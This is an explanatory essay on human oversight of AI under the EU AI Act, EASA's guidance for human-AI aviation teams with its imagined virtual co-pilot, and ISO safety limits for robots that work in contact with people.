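Suppose a caseworker in a city benefits office decides a housing benefit claim together with an AI system that the office bought for this purpose. At 10:00 the system summarises a 60-page file and lists three open questions. The summary omits a letter on page 41 in which the claimant's employer confirms a cut in working hours. At 10:10 the caseworker corrects the system, which has used last year's income limit. At 10:25 the system proposes a refusal because the claimant earns too much. The caseworker objects to how it counted savings, and the system recalculates but still proposes a refusal. By 10:45 they have a draft, about half of it in the caseworker's words. The caseworker reads it through, changes a sentence and signs at 11:00. The decision is wrong because the claimant qualifies on the shorter hours.

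The decisive moment came at 10:00, when the caseworker accepted the summary as a fair picture of the file, before there was any decision to oversee. The correction at 10:10 was real oversight, but it fixed a smaller error and may have left the caseworker feeling that the checking was done. The signature was the most obvious moment for oversight, and at 10:59 the caseworker still had every power in Article 14 and could have thrown the draft away. But the draft agreed with the summary, and even a careful reading would not have revealed a letter that neither of them mentioned.

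Article 14 refers only to the system's "output", so it is unclear which of these moments counts. If the output is the final draft, the caseworker is checking text that is partly their own. If every reply is an output, there may be thirty in the hour, and the caseworker should be able to reverse each one. The law allows the caseworker to reverse the summary at 10:50, but that would mean reading the file and starting again, which is unlikely with the next appointment at 11:15. A stop button would end the session but would not bring back the letter.

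Apart from the two-person check on identifications, the article does not require the overseer to stand apart from the work. But it lists actions such as monitoring, overriding and interrupting, which suggest that the system produces its output by itself while someone watches. In the benefits office, the person who is supposed to watch has spent the hour helping to produce the output.

The office could still arrange the work to make oversight possible. The caseworker could skim the file and write down the main questions before opening the summary, to have something to compare it with. A colleague who had not seen the conversation could decide a sample of claims again from the original files. The office could then use the logs to find where the letter dropped out. These steps fit within the Act, but they redefine oversight as how the office organises the whole hour, including the power of veto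 at the end.

### Does the law ignore reciprocal relationships?

Lisi, Carnevale and colleagues (2024), who study the ethics and law of symbiotic AI at Bari, suggest that the gap is wider. In *Acceptability of Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, they write that the European legal framework gives "minimal consideration" to technologies in which humans and machines have a reciprocal relationship. They make this claim in a single sentence, without a supporting argument. Their short conference paper dates from May 2024 and refers to the proposal for the Act, since the final text appeared only in July. The claim is therefore weak evidence, but anyone can check it against the current law.

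The claim is too strong if taken literally. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act's reference to automation bias shows that lawmakers had thought about how a system affects the person using it. A reciprocal relationship with the user also does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules.

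However, each of these provisions covers only one direction of influence. Article 15 covers what the system picks up from its use, and Article 14 covers the person's tendency to defer to the system. No provision sets a standard for how well the person and the system perform together, or requires a review when the division of work between them shifts. Lisi and colleagues are close to right if "reciprocal" means that each side changes the other.

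The Act's exemptions also assume that the machine's work can be separated from the person's. A system used for a listed purpose can escape high-risk status if, for example, it only does preparatory work for an assessment or improves the result of a completed human activity. That separation is hard to make in the benefits office, where the caseworker and the system wrote alternate paragraphs.

Data protection law offers a partial model for such cases. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, and the lender's formal power to decide otherwise did not exempt the score. A similar test for the benefits office would measure how much the refusal depended on the 10:00 summary.

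Lisi and colleagues propose "significant human control" as a legal condition for symbiosis, an idea they borrow from United Nations debates on autonomous weapons. They link it to fair and transparent procedures and to people's responsibility for the shared process. The proposal still needs a way to tell whether control is significant after an hour or a year of joint work.

### Whether overseers catch errors

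The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that required oversight works even in the simpler case, in which a person reviews a finished recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't. Green also argues that such policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems, since a person is supposedly overseeing them.

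Newer experiments support the first objection. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a study in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, so inattention was probably not the only problem. The study concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule the system.

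Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened job applications. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The AI influenced even some participants who considered its recommendations poor.

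Both experiments concern bias, which is hard to see in a single file, and people may be better at spotting a wrong date or a missing signature. The participants also had no part in producing the recommendations they received. Neither result shows how someone would behave after months with the same system. With familiarity, a caseworker might learn the system's typical mistakes or might come to see checking as unnecessary.

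### Who takes the blame

If overseers often miss errors, it matters who is held responsible for those errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology and its builders in the same way. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

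The AI Act does not do this to overseers. Its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, and a caseworker who signs a wrong decision does not break Article 14 or 26. The risk arises afterwards, inside the office. The caseworker's name is on the refusal and the log shows that they corrected the system twice, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the caseworker was in charge. If anyone compared the same log with the file, they would see that the system left out the letter.

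### The case for making oversight work

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures occur when organisations appoint an overseer without giving that person the means to do the job. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the overseer needs "a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save much more later. Article 26 already requires that overseers have training, authority and support. It does not mention time, but an employer who allows four minutes per file would struggle to show that it provides the necessary support.

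Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. The gain from this brief exercise was modest, and it does not show that training would keep working for months. Authority may matter more for professionals like those in the Joint Research Centre's study, who put their employer's interests first.

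Green's alternative is compatible with this reply. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. A benefits office that believed its training worked could test it by planting known errors in a sample of files and counting how many the caseworkers found. Article 14 requires effective oversight but not this kind of evidence, although the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias may add a similar requirement.

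### The British call for human control

The demand for human control has spread beyond the EU. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

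Burnham's main concern is whether people can still direct the development of AI as a whole, which is control on a different scale from Article 14. A country could keep that control while its caseworkers sign whatever the system drafts. It could also lose that control while its caseworkers review every draft carefully, since they have no influence over how a laboratory trains its next model. The call does not yet create legal duties at either level, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

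## A regulator's version: the European aviation agency on human-AI teams

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, apply to aircraft only indirectly, through EU aviation rules that have to take them into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and prepares those rules, began adapting the 2019 guidelines before the Act was final. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It is probably the most detailed official attempt so far to apply the guidelines to teams of people and AI systems.

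The 283-page document sets well over a hundred objectives for companies that want approval for a system based on machine learning, which might help pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance engineers. The objectives are not binding. EASA wrote them to give companies an early view of what it expects to require, and for many objectives it also suggests how a company could show that it complies.

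### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems mainly by how they share authority with the user. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the person choose between options | Full |
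| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions by itself, under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while the person can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

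A program that predicts how fast aircraft will climb is at Level 1A, and one that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot is at Level 1B. At Level 2A, a system might set up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to land. At Level 3A, one person might supervise a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight when an alert sounds.

EASA's definitions of levels 2A and 2B differ only slightly. At both levels, the person can monitor the system and intervene in any of its actions. At 2A the person can also cross-check every decision, whereas at 2B the system takes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence". The person can still undo the results of such a decision but may not have known about it beforehand.

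Each system has one fixed level, the highest at which it can operate. A system that collaborates for two minutes of a six-hour flight still has to meet the objectives for Level 2B. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, by contrast, a pair of collaborators can move up or down as they work.

### A virtual co-pilot

EASA illustrates Level 2B with an imaginary virtual co-pilot called Proxima. An airliner with a single pilot is flying from Paris to Frankfurt. During the descent, at about 10,000 feet, a failure disconnects the autopilot. The pilot decides to continue the approach and fly by hand to the runway, which leaves little attention for anything else. Proxima can extend the landing gear, enter the route into the flight computer, talk to air traffic control and deal with the failure. It also monitors the pilot for signs of overload or incapacitation.

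Under cooperation, Proxima would help the pilot reach the pilot's goal, following a division of tasks that the designers set in advance. It would report what it was doing, but it and the pilot would not need a shared understanding of the flight. Under collaboration, the pilot and Proxima would work towards a shared goal and solve problems together. This would require communication and what EASA calls shared situation awareness, meaning a common understanding of what is happening and what will probably happen next. EASA acknowledges that a machine has no awareness, so it uses the term "situation representation" for the machine.

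Collaboration also allows the pilot and the system to reallocate tasks in real time. A pilot could hand over the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask Proxima to run a single check during a busy moment. Each task belongs to only one of them at a time. In one of EASA's examples, the AI system controls speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and leaves the throttles alone.

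A fixed "allocation scheme" limits these exchanges by listing every task the system could ever take on. The "allocation pattern" is the division of tasks at a given moment. At Level 2A the designers also set the pattern in advance, while at Level 2B it can change during the flight.

This partly solves a problem that the Bari framework left open, the gradual shift of work from person to machine. Proxima cannot pick up a new kind of task through habit, because someone would have to change its design first. Pilots can still come to rely on it more for the tasks it already does. A pilot might hand over the radio on one flight in ten during the first year and on almost every flight by the third. Proxima would be doing only what its developer had tested, but the pilot would get much less practice.

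The guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when EASA approves them. Proxima can adapt to a pilot's workload during a flight, but it can't learn from the pilot's corrections over the years. It would therefore fail the Bari group's test for symbiotic AI, which requires corrections to change the model's later behaviour. Freezing the model keeps the approval tests valid and leaves all long-term adaptation to the pilot.

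Proxima is still far from being used in ordinary cockpits. EASA will at first accept machine learning only below its two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which cover the most safety-critical functions. A co-pilot for a single-pilot airliner would very likely fall under those levels. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists more modest examples of current work, such as spotting other aircraft on camera, inspecting parts and detecting objects on runways.

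### What happens to the seven requirements

EASA asks every applicant for an ethics-based assessment that takes the seven European requirements into account. It adapted ALTAI's questions to aviation and answered many of them by pointing to its own technical objectives. The codes in the table refer to its ethics objectives.

| European requirement | What EASA does with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
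| Human agency and oversight | Ties oversight to the level of the system; rules out overreliance, attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation (ET-02) | Redefined |
| Technical robustness and safety | Keeps aviation's safety assessments and adds methods for machine learning | Carried over |
| Privacy and data governance | Requires compliance with data protection law (ET-03) | Carried over |
| Transparency | Fits explanations to the task, the user and the moment | Redefined |
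| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Covers unfair bias as far as it could harm performance or safety (ET-04) | Redefined more narrowly |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Requires disclosure of AI (ET-05), an environmental analysis (ET-06), and training for new and fading skills (ET-07 and ET-08) | Carried over, except for skills, which it redefines |
| Accountability | Covers audits and risk management, and leaves the rest to other authorities | Carried over in part |

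Safety changes least in principle, because a system with machine learning must be at least as safe as an equivalent traditional one. The methods for assessing safety have to change, because conventional assessments are based on the assumption that only hardware fails at random, while a trained model can be wrong about an input that differs from its training data. Developers therefore have to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data cover those conditions.

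Aviation was also already judging people and machines together. EU rules on air traffic control define a "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, and a safety assessment must cover whichever of these is changing. Treating a human-AI team as the unit whose safety matters fits easily with that definition.

Transparency changes more, since EASA separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that help someone during a flight. An investigator may want every detail of how a model reached its output, while a pilot needs a short explanation at the right time. Proxima should tell the pilot before it lowers the landing gear, for example, because the extra drag affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation might be more useful afterwards. EASA also treats training on how the system works as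 part of transparency, since it lets pilots interpret the system's actions without asking.

The amount of detail in an explanation can depend on the pilot's expertise, workload and trust in the system. EASA reasons that pilots may accept a shorter explanation if they trust the system and ask for more if they don't. This saves time but could be dangerous, because a pilot who trusts Proxima too much would receive less of the information that might correct that mistake. Elsewhere EASA is more careful about trust, noting that a good explanation can rightly lower it, for example by warning of a malfunction.

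EASA treats fairness more narrowly. It encourages applicants to look for any unfair impact, but directs them to ALTAI's questions on fairness only when that impact is relevant to safety. Speech recognition that works badly for some accents would count, since an AI co-pilot that mishears the captain is unsafe, and EASA mentions accents when it discusses training data. But a system that assesses trainee pilots and marks one group down slightly might harm careers without affecting safety.

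Close collaboration strains privacy more than any other principle. To estimate a pilot's workload, Proxima might use cameras and eye tracking, and measure the pilot's grip force, sweat, heart signals and even brain activity. The pilot would have to know about any recording of personal data, and data protection law would apply. Issue 02 leaves it to the next issue of the concept paper to give guidance on who owns the data from such interactions and who may use it.

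### The oversight test for overreliance

Objective ET-02 turns ALTAI's questions about over-reliance and attachment into a prohibition. EASA requires the applicant to ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating over-reliance or attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. A system with the potential to do any of these is not acceptable in aviation.

A ban on overreliance has to allow ordinary reliance, since a co-pilot is of little use if nobody relies on it. EASA distinguishes the two by whether the user can still oversee the system. A pilot may choose to depend on Proxima, but this becomes overreliance if the pilot can no longer oversee it. EASA wants developers to test whether users can actually perform this oversight.

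In practice, an examiner could put a pilot in a simulator and have Proxima read back a wrong altitude to air traffic control. If the pilot notices and corrects the error, they still have the capacity for oversight, at least for that task. A pilot who can no longer follow the radio while Proxima handles it has lost that capacity, even on flights where Proxima makes no mistakes. The simulator test can reveal this loss before an accident or a wrong output occurs on a real flight.

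However, a pilot may be able to check Proxima but stop doing so after two hundred uneventful flights. This is automation bias, and a test of capacity would probably miss it because people pay more attention when an examiner is watching. EASA's glossary also defines overreliance more broadly, as relying on or trusting a system excessively, which would include this pilot. A simulator test of what pilots can do would fit the narrower definition, but the broader one needs a test of what they do on a normal working day.

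The words "no risk" are also hard to take literally. In its section on human error, EASA expects AI systems to become more reliable and more common, and people to then rely on them without fully understanding their limits. It predicts people will be more likely to follow wrong output as systems move from Level 1B to 2A to 2B. If this is right, every Level 2B system carries some risk of overreliance, and ET-02, read strictly, would ban them all. The objective makes more sense as a demand to reduce the risk until users reliably pass the oversight test.

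EASA is less clear about attachment, which it describes as an emotional bond, different from the more practical dependence involved in overreliance. Yet the only test it names for ET-02 is the oversight test, which someone fond of the system could easily pass. EASA does recognise that human-like conversation can give people too much confidence in what a system can do. Its remedy is for the system to provide information about its capabilities and limits.

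### Keeping pilots' skills

EASA describes a procedure for addressing deskilling, the subject of objective ET-08. The applicant assesses which skills users could lose, works out what training they need and provides ways to keep those skills, such as practice in a controlled environment. The training programme ends with an evaluation of whether users are still proficient enough. A companion objective, ET-07, covers the new skills a system requires and recommends on-the-job mentoring as well as training.

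EASA expects the analysis and the training to be stricter at Level 2B than at 2A. It gives no reason, but one possible reason is that designers know in advance which tasks the pilot will stop performing at 2A, while at 2B the pilot might hand over any task in the allocation scheme and might have to take any of them back. If Proxima failed during the approach to Frankfurt, the pilot would suddenly have to handle the radio, the route and the landing gear while still flying by hand, so practising manual flying alone would not be enough preparation.

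This redefines the principle by requiring companies to plan for and measure deskilling, rather than treating it as a possible side effect. Aviation can do this more easily than most fields because pilots already train in simulators and take regular tests. The objective does not specify how much skill a pilot may lose or how often to check. It also does not cover whether collaboration makes people better at their work, and neither do the Bari principles.

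### Proposing, arguing and sharing out tasks

The 34 objectives on human factors contain most of what is new. The 2019 guidelines cover what users should know about a system and how they can intervene. EASA also wants a collaborating system to contribute to the discussion. The agency draws partly on crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to use all available people, equipment and procedures to fly safely. Teams that include AI need an equivalent, which EASA calls "human-AI resource management".

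Suppose the pilot wants to fly straight to the runway after the autopilot fails, but Proxima calculates that ten minutes in a holding pattern would leave more time to prepare. Proxima should be able to propose the hold, compare the two plans on factors such as time and workload, and give its reasons. The pilot can refuse, and Proxima must then be able to act on the refusal. If the pilot replies that the weather in Frankfurt is getting worse, Proxima must be able to take this into account.

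EASA wants such arguments because people under stress can fix on one solution and stop considering others. In time-critical situations, EASA says the system should also detect poor decisions by the user, raise an alert and help. The system could recognise such a situation from the phase of flight, the pace of the pilot's inputs or stress in the pilot's voice. EASA adds that a decision is poor only in relation to the information the person had at the time.

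This objective is demanding and could backfire. A mistaken objection from Proxima at 500 feet would add to the pilot's workload, which Proxima is meant to reduce, and after a few false alarms the pilot might ignore a correct warning. EASA asks that the system leave the pilot enough time to act but sets no limit on false alarms.

When something breaks, the system should identify the problem and its cause, propose a solution and explain the consequences, even when the failure is its own. If the best solution is to switch Proxima off, the pilot needs to know which information and help they will lose.

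Reallocating tasks creates new errors. EASA describes a user who expects the AI system to perform a task that the current pattern assigns to the user. The programmer and agent who each left the final tests to the other made the same mistake. To prevent this, EASA says the user must be able to see which pattern is in force and exactly which tasks belong to whom.

Aviation often uses a "two man rule", under which one person checks another's decision before it takes effect. If procedures require such a check on an AI system's decision, the system should request it from the user early enough for the user to reject the decision. When an AI system replaces one of the two people, the new procedure must work at least as well as the old one. Pilots' unions such as the European Cockpit Association doubt that this is possible for airliners and oppose single-pilot flights.

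Shared awareness could weaken the second opinion. EASA wants the shared picture of the situation to reflect the user's own, and says Proxima should be able to change its picture at the user's request. It also wants Proxima to notice the pilot's mistakes. These aims conflict if the pilot's picture is wrong. If the pilot believes the aircraft is lined up with the left runway when it is approaching the one on the right, and Proxima adopts that belief, neither will catch the error. The caseworker and the system in the benefits office had a similar problem with the missing letter.

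A safer design would let Proxima keep a separate record based on its own sensors, and show the pilot where the two pictures differ. This would fit EASA's other objectives, including one for the system to build its own representation of the situation. But the concept paper does not rank the objectives, so the applicant would have to decide which comes first when they conflict.

### Repairing misunderstandings

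Communication is essential at Level 2B, and EASA treats communication failures as a safety problem that designers must solve. It distinguishes misunderstanding from misinterpretation. Suppose Proxima announces that it will lower the landing gear "in ten". If noise drowns out the number, the pilot has misunderstood the message, because part of its literal meaning is missing. A pilot who hears every word but takes "ten" to mean ten miles instead of ten seconds has misinterpreted it.

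The system should be able to detect both from what the pilot does next. A reply that doesn't fit, an unexpected movement of the controls or the same request made three times in a minute can each be a sign. The system then has to resolve the problem, for example by repeating the message with more emphasis on the unclear part, asking what the pilot intends or showing the information on a screen.

EASA sees a trade-off between ordinary speech and a fixed vocabulary like the one used on aviation radio. Ordinary speech is flexible and pilots don't have to learn commands, but it leaves more room for error. A fixed vocabulary is more precise but harder to remember. The system should therefore monitor how well the conversation is going and switch to the fixed vocabulary when performance drops. It should also take turns, stay quiet while the pilot is talking to air traffic control, and interrupt only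 for something more urgent.

Pilots must be able to turn off the spoken conversation and still receive the information in another way, so EASA insists that a mute button is not enough. ALTAI has a stop procedure for ending an operation safely, but nothing about continuing to work together after one channel fails.

These duties to communicate, argue and renegotiate tasks are new by the standard used here, but they are familiar to anyone who has trained in a crew, and the evidence for them comes mostly from human crews. EASA conceded in 2024 that nobody fully understood the complexity of human-AI teams, and that available technology might not be able to meet some of the agency's objectives. Proxima is a thought experiment, so it can illustrate what the objectives mean but can't show whether a pilot and a machine that met them would fly more safely than two pilots.

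### Partial authority and full accountability

A pilot at Level 2B has partial authority, but EASA says that the user "consistently remains accountable" for the operation. The agency considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 and plans to reconsider it only for Level 3, where the system has full authority.

This is the weakest part of the adaptation. Suppose Proxima, handling the radio, accepts permission to descend that was meant for another aircraft and lowers the target altitude to start the descent. The pilot, busy flying by hand, follows the new target. The pilot could have intervened, as Level 2B requires, but only after noticing a decision that Proxima had made alone. Holding the pilot accountable for that decision comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

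EASA's position has some support in existing practice. Captains already answer for flights on which the co-pilot makes many of the decisions, and a clear rule about who is in charge can prevent confusion. But a human co-pilot also has duties and can lose their licence, so responsibility does not fall on the captain alone. EASA briefly mentions "licensing" AI agents as a distant possibility, without saying who would answer for a licensed agent's mistakes.

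Its requirements for recording data are more practical. Systems must store enough data for investigators to examine an accident. In the example, a good record would show that Proxima accepted the wrong message and when the pilot could first have noticed. This would make it harder to blame the pilot simply for having been in command.

### What aviation professionals think

In its 2024–2025 survey on *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA collected the views of 231 aviation professionals. Their mean rating was 4.4 on a 7-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. This average could mean that most respondents were mildly positive, or that enthusiasts and opponents nearly cancelled each other out.

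It is also a small group for an industry in which pilots, controllers and engineers would work with AI in very different ways. Opinions about future systems help identify what people would accept, but they can't show whether pilots would keep their skills or notice Proxima's mistakes after several years of flying with it.

### From guidance to rules

EASA has started to turn the guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It aims to cover the parts of aviation named in the Act first and to allow the framework to be extended to others. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across aviation.

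The proposal appears to split ET-02 in two. The slides in EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which invite comments on NPA 2025-07, still require Level 2 systems to carry no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. The requirement no longer mentions overreliance, which Waller, who represents EASA in Southeast Asia, explains has moved to the human-factors part of the framework.

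The move makes sense, because overreliance depends heavily on workload, training and display design, which human-factors specialists already study. It could also make the rule more realistic by replacing a flat ban with something engineers can measure and reduce. But without the clear prohibition that still applies to attachment, overreliance could become just one design concern among many. According to the slides, Level 2 systems and the plans for operating them must also not have "socially unacceptable characteristics". Companies will need a much fuller explanation of that phrase before they can test for it.

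AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency would consult on its first proposal for three months and issue a second in 2026. The second had not appeared in EASA's list of recent work by September 2026. Through the wider rulemaking project, EASA intends to amend many existing regulations, including those on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences. The aircrew and licensing rules could matter more for deskilling than the design specifications, because they determine what people must be able to do to keep their jobs.

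In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the paper to systems with less human involvement by adding Level 3, at which the user may be in a different place or absent. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current programme.

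In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described a slightly revised scale, with a new Level 0 for systems that process information with no link to decisions. It also proposed that the effort put into checking a system should grow with the safety risk and with how much people rely on it. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but would need it otherwise.

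The same paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's planned role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For a single pilot flying by hand with Proxima on the radio, this is a better question than whether an override button exists. For Level 3, EASA also asks who remains responsible for a decision, a question it could put off while a pilot was on board.

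## Robots that share a workspace: safety when contact is allowed

Unlike an AI co-pilot, a factory robot can injure its human partner by bumping into them. Engineers used to prevent this by keeping people out, usually with a fence whose gate stopped the robot when opened. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have introduced lighter robots with rounded edges, often called cobots, to work beside people without a fence. Safety engineers therefore had to decide how close a moving robot may come to a person and how hard it may touch them.

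### From fences to shared workbenches

The main rules are voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. In 2016 ISO supplemented it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits for contact between robots and people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part that covers complete installations, incorporated most of that specification.

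The 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the robot, its program, the part being handled and the surrounding equipment. The same kind of installation can be harmless when it moves a box of paper tissues and dangerous when it moves a hot metal bolt. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots gave the example of a "wimpy" robot that can be dangerous because it handles a knife.

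The 2019 guidelines mostly treat safety as a property of a system, whereas ISO's rules apply to the whole arrangement of robot, tool, task and person. ISO's rules cover only workplaces with adult workers and little or no public access, so a robot in a care home would need other rules.

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways to share a space:

- Monitored stop: the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area.
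- Hand guiding: the worker leads the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but only within limits for each part of the body.

The 2025 edition keeps the last three as types of collaboration, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

### Keeping a protective distance

With speed and separation monitoring, laser scanners or cameras measure how far away the nearest person is. In the simplest version, the robot's speed may not exceed this distance divided by the time the robot needs to stop. A robot that stops in half a second may approach at 2 metres per second when the person is a metre away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when they are 25 centimetres away. A full calculation also allows for the person's movement, sensor delays and measurement errors.

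This method still keeps people and robots apart, but it replaces the fence with a moving boundary. It works well when a worker only occasionally walks past. If the worker and the robot have to put parts into the same gearbox, however, the robot will spend much of the day waiting. People also move unexpectedly, so contact is still possible even with good sensors.

### How fast a robot may hit a hand

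Power and force limiting assumes that contact will happen. It distinguishes a brief bump, in which the body part can move away, from clamping, in which the robot presses it against something. The limits are based largely on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. Pain normally starts before injury, which gives a margin of safety. For contact of less than half a second, the permitted force is twice as high, except on the head.

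Engineers then have to convert a permitted force into a permitted speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula step by step. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, with a spring between them that represents soft tissue. When the robot hits a hand at rest, the spring compresses until both are moving at the same speed. At that moment it holds the energy ½μv², where v is the speed at which they met and μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

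μ = 1 / (1/robot mass + 1/body-part mass)

A spring of stiffness k that is pressed with force F holds the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the values for the hand. The permitted force is 140 newtons, or 280 for a brief bump. The hand's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 per metre), and its effective mass is 0.6 kilograms. The moving parts of the UR10e, for example, a common robot model, weigh about 30 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 counts half of this plus the load, so the robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms when it carries nothing.

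If the hand is free to move, the reduced mass is 0.577 kilograms:

v = 280 / √(0.577 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 metres per second

If the hand lies against the workbench, it can't move away, and the robot's full 15 kilograms count. With the 140-newton limit for lasting pressure, the result is very different:

v = 140 / √(15 × 75,000) ≈ 0.13 metres per second

The robot takes about 0.7 seconds to carry a part one metre across the bench at the higher speed and 7.6 seconds at the lower speed, ignoring the time it needs to speed up and slow down. Over 500 movements in a shift, the difference comes to nearly an hour. Moving a metal bracket so that it can no longer trap anyone's fingers may therefore improve productivity more than buying a better robot.

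The limits also vary greatly by body part. In the table, the first three columns of numbers come from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, and the last gives the formula's result for a brief, free contact with the same 15-kilogram robot.

| Body part | Permitted force when clamped (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit for a bump (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
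| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

At 1.35 metres per second, a robot covers the last 30 centimetres to a worker's hand in 0.22 seconds, which is about as long as a person needs to start reacting. A person can't press a stop button soon enough to protect the hand. Human oversight still matters for deciding whether and how to use the robot, but protection from the impact has to be built in.

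### How reliable the limits are

The calculation gives a more precise result than the evidence supports. ISO/TS 15066 describes its limits as based on few experiments and open to revision. Its rule for the robot's mass is also rough, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's position and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule is often too cautious, but that in some positions it underestimates the mass and allows too high a speed.

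Zanella and colleagues find a more serious problem with clamping. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand, but its formula still treats the hand as a light object that can recoil. Read this way, the formula would permit a speed of 0.67 metres per second in the example above, instead of 0.13. Two engineers could therefore both follow the specification and set speeds that differ by a factor of five. They conclude that the specification's method may underestimate the risk of clamping, most of all for the neck, arms and hands. The 2025 edition keeps the limits unchanged in an annex that is only informative, although its annex on protective distances is binding.

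Measurements can also show the formula is too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collisions between three robots and a device that imitates the back of a hand. In free collisions, a soft cover reduced the impact force by about 40%. In some set-ups, a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and still stay within the force limits. The results varied with the direction of impact, how the robot stopped and several other settings, so Svarny and colleagues recommend measuring forces at the actual workplace.

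### What EU machinery law adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation makes health and safety requirements binding on manufacturers. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

Its requirements cover more than physical injury. The ergonomics section, reproduced by the Italian safety website Certifico, requires manufacturers to eliminate or minimize the operator's discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress". They must also allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, and avoid monitoring tasks that demand long concentration.

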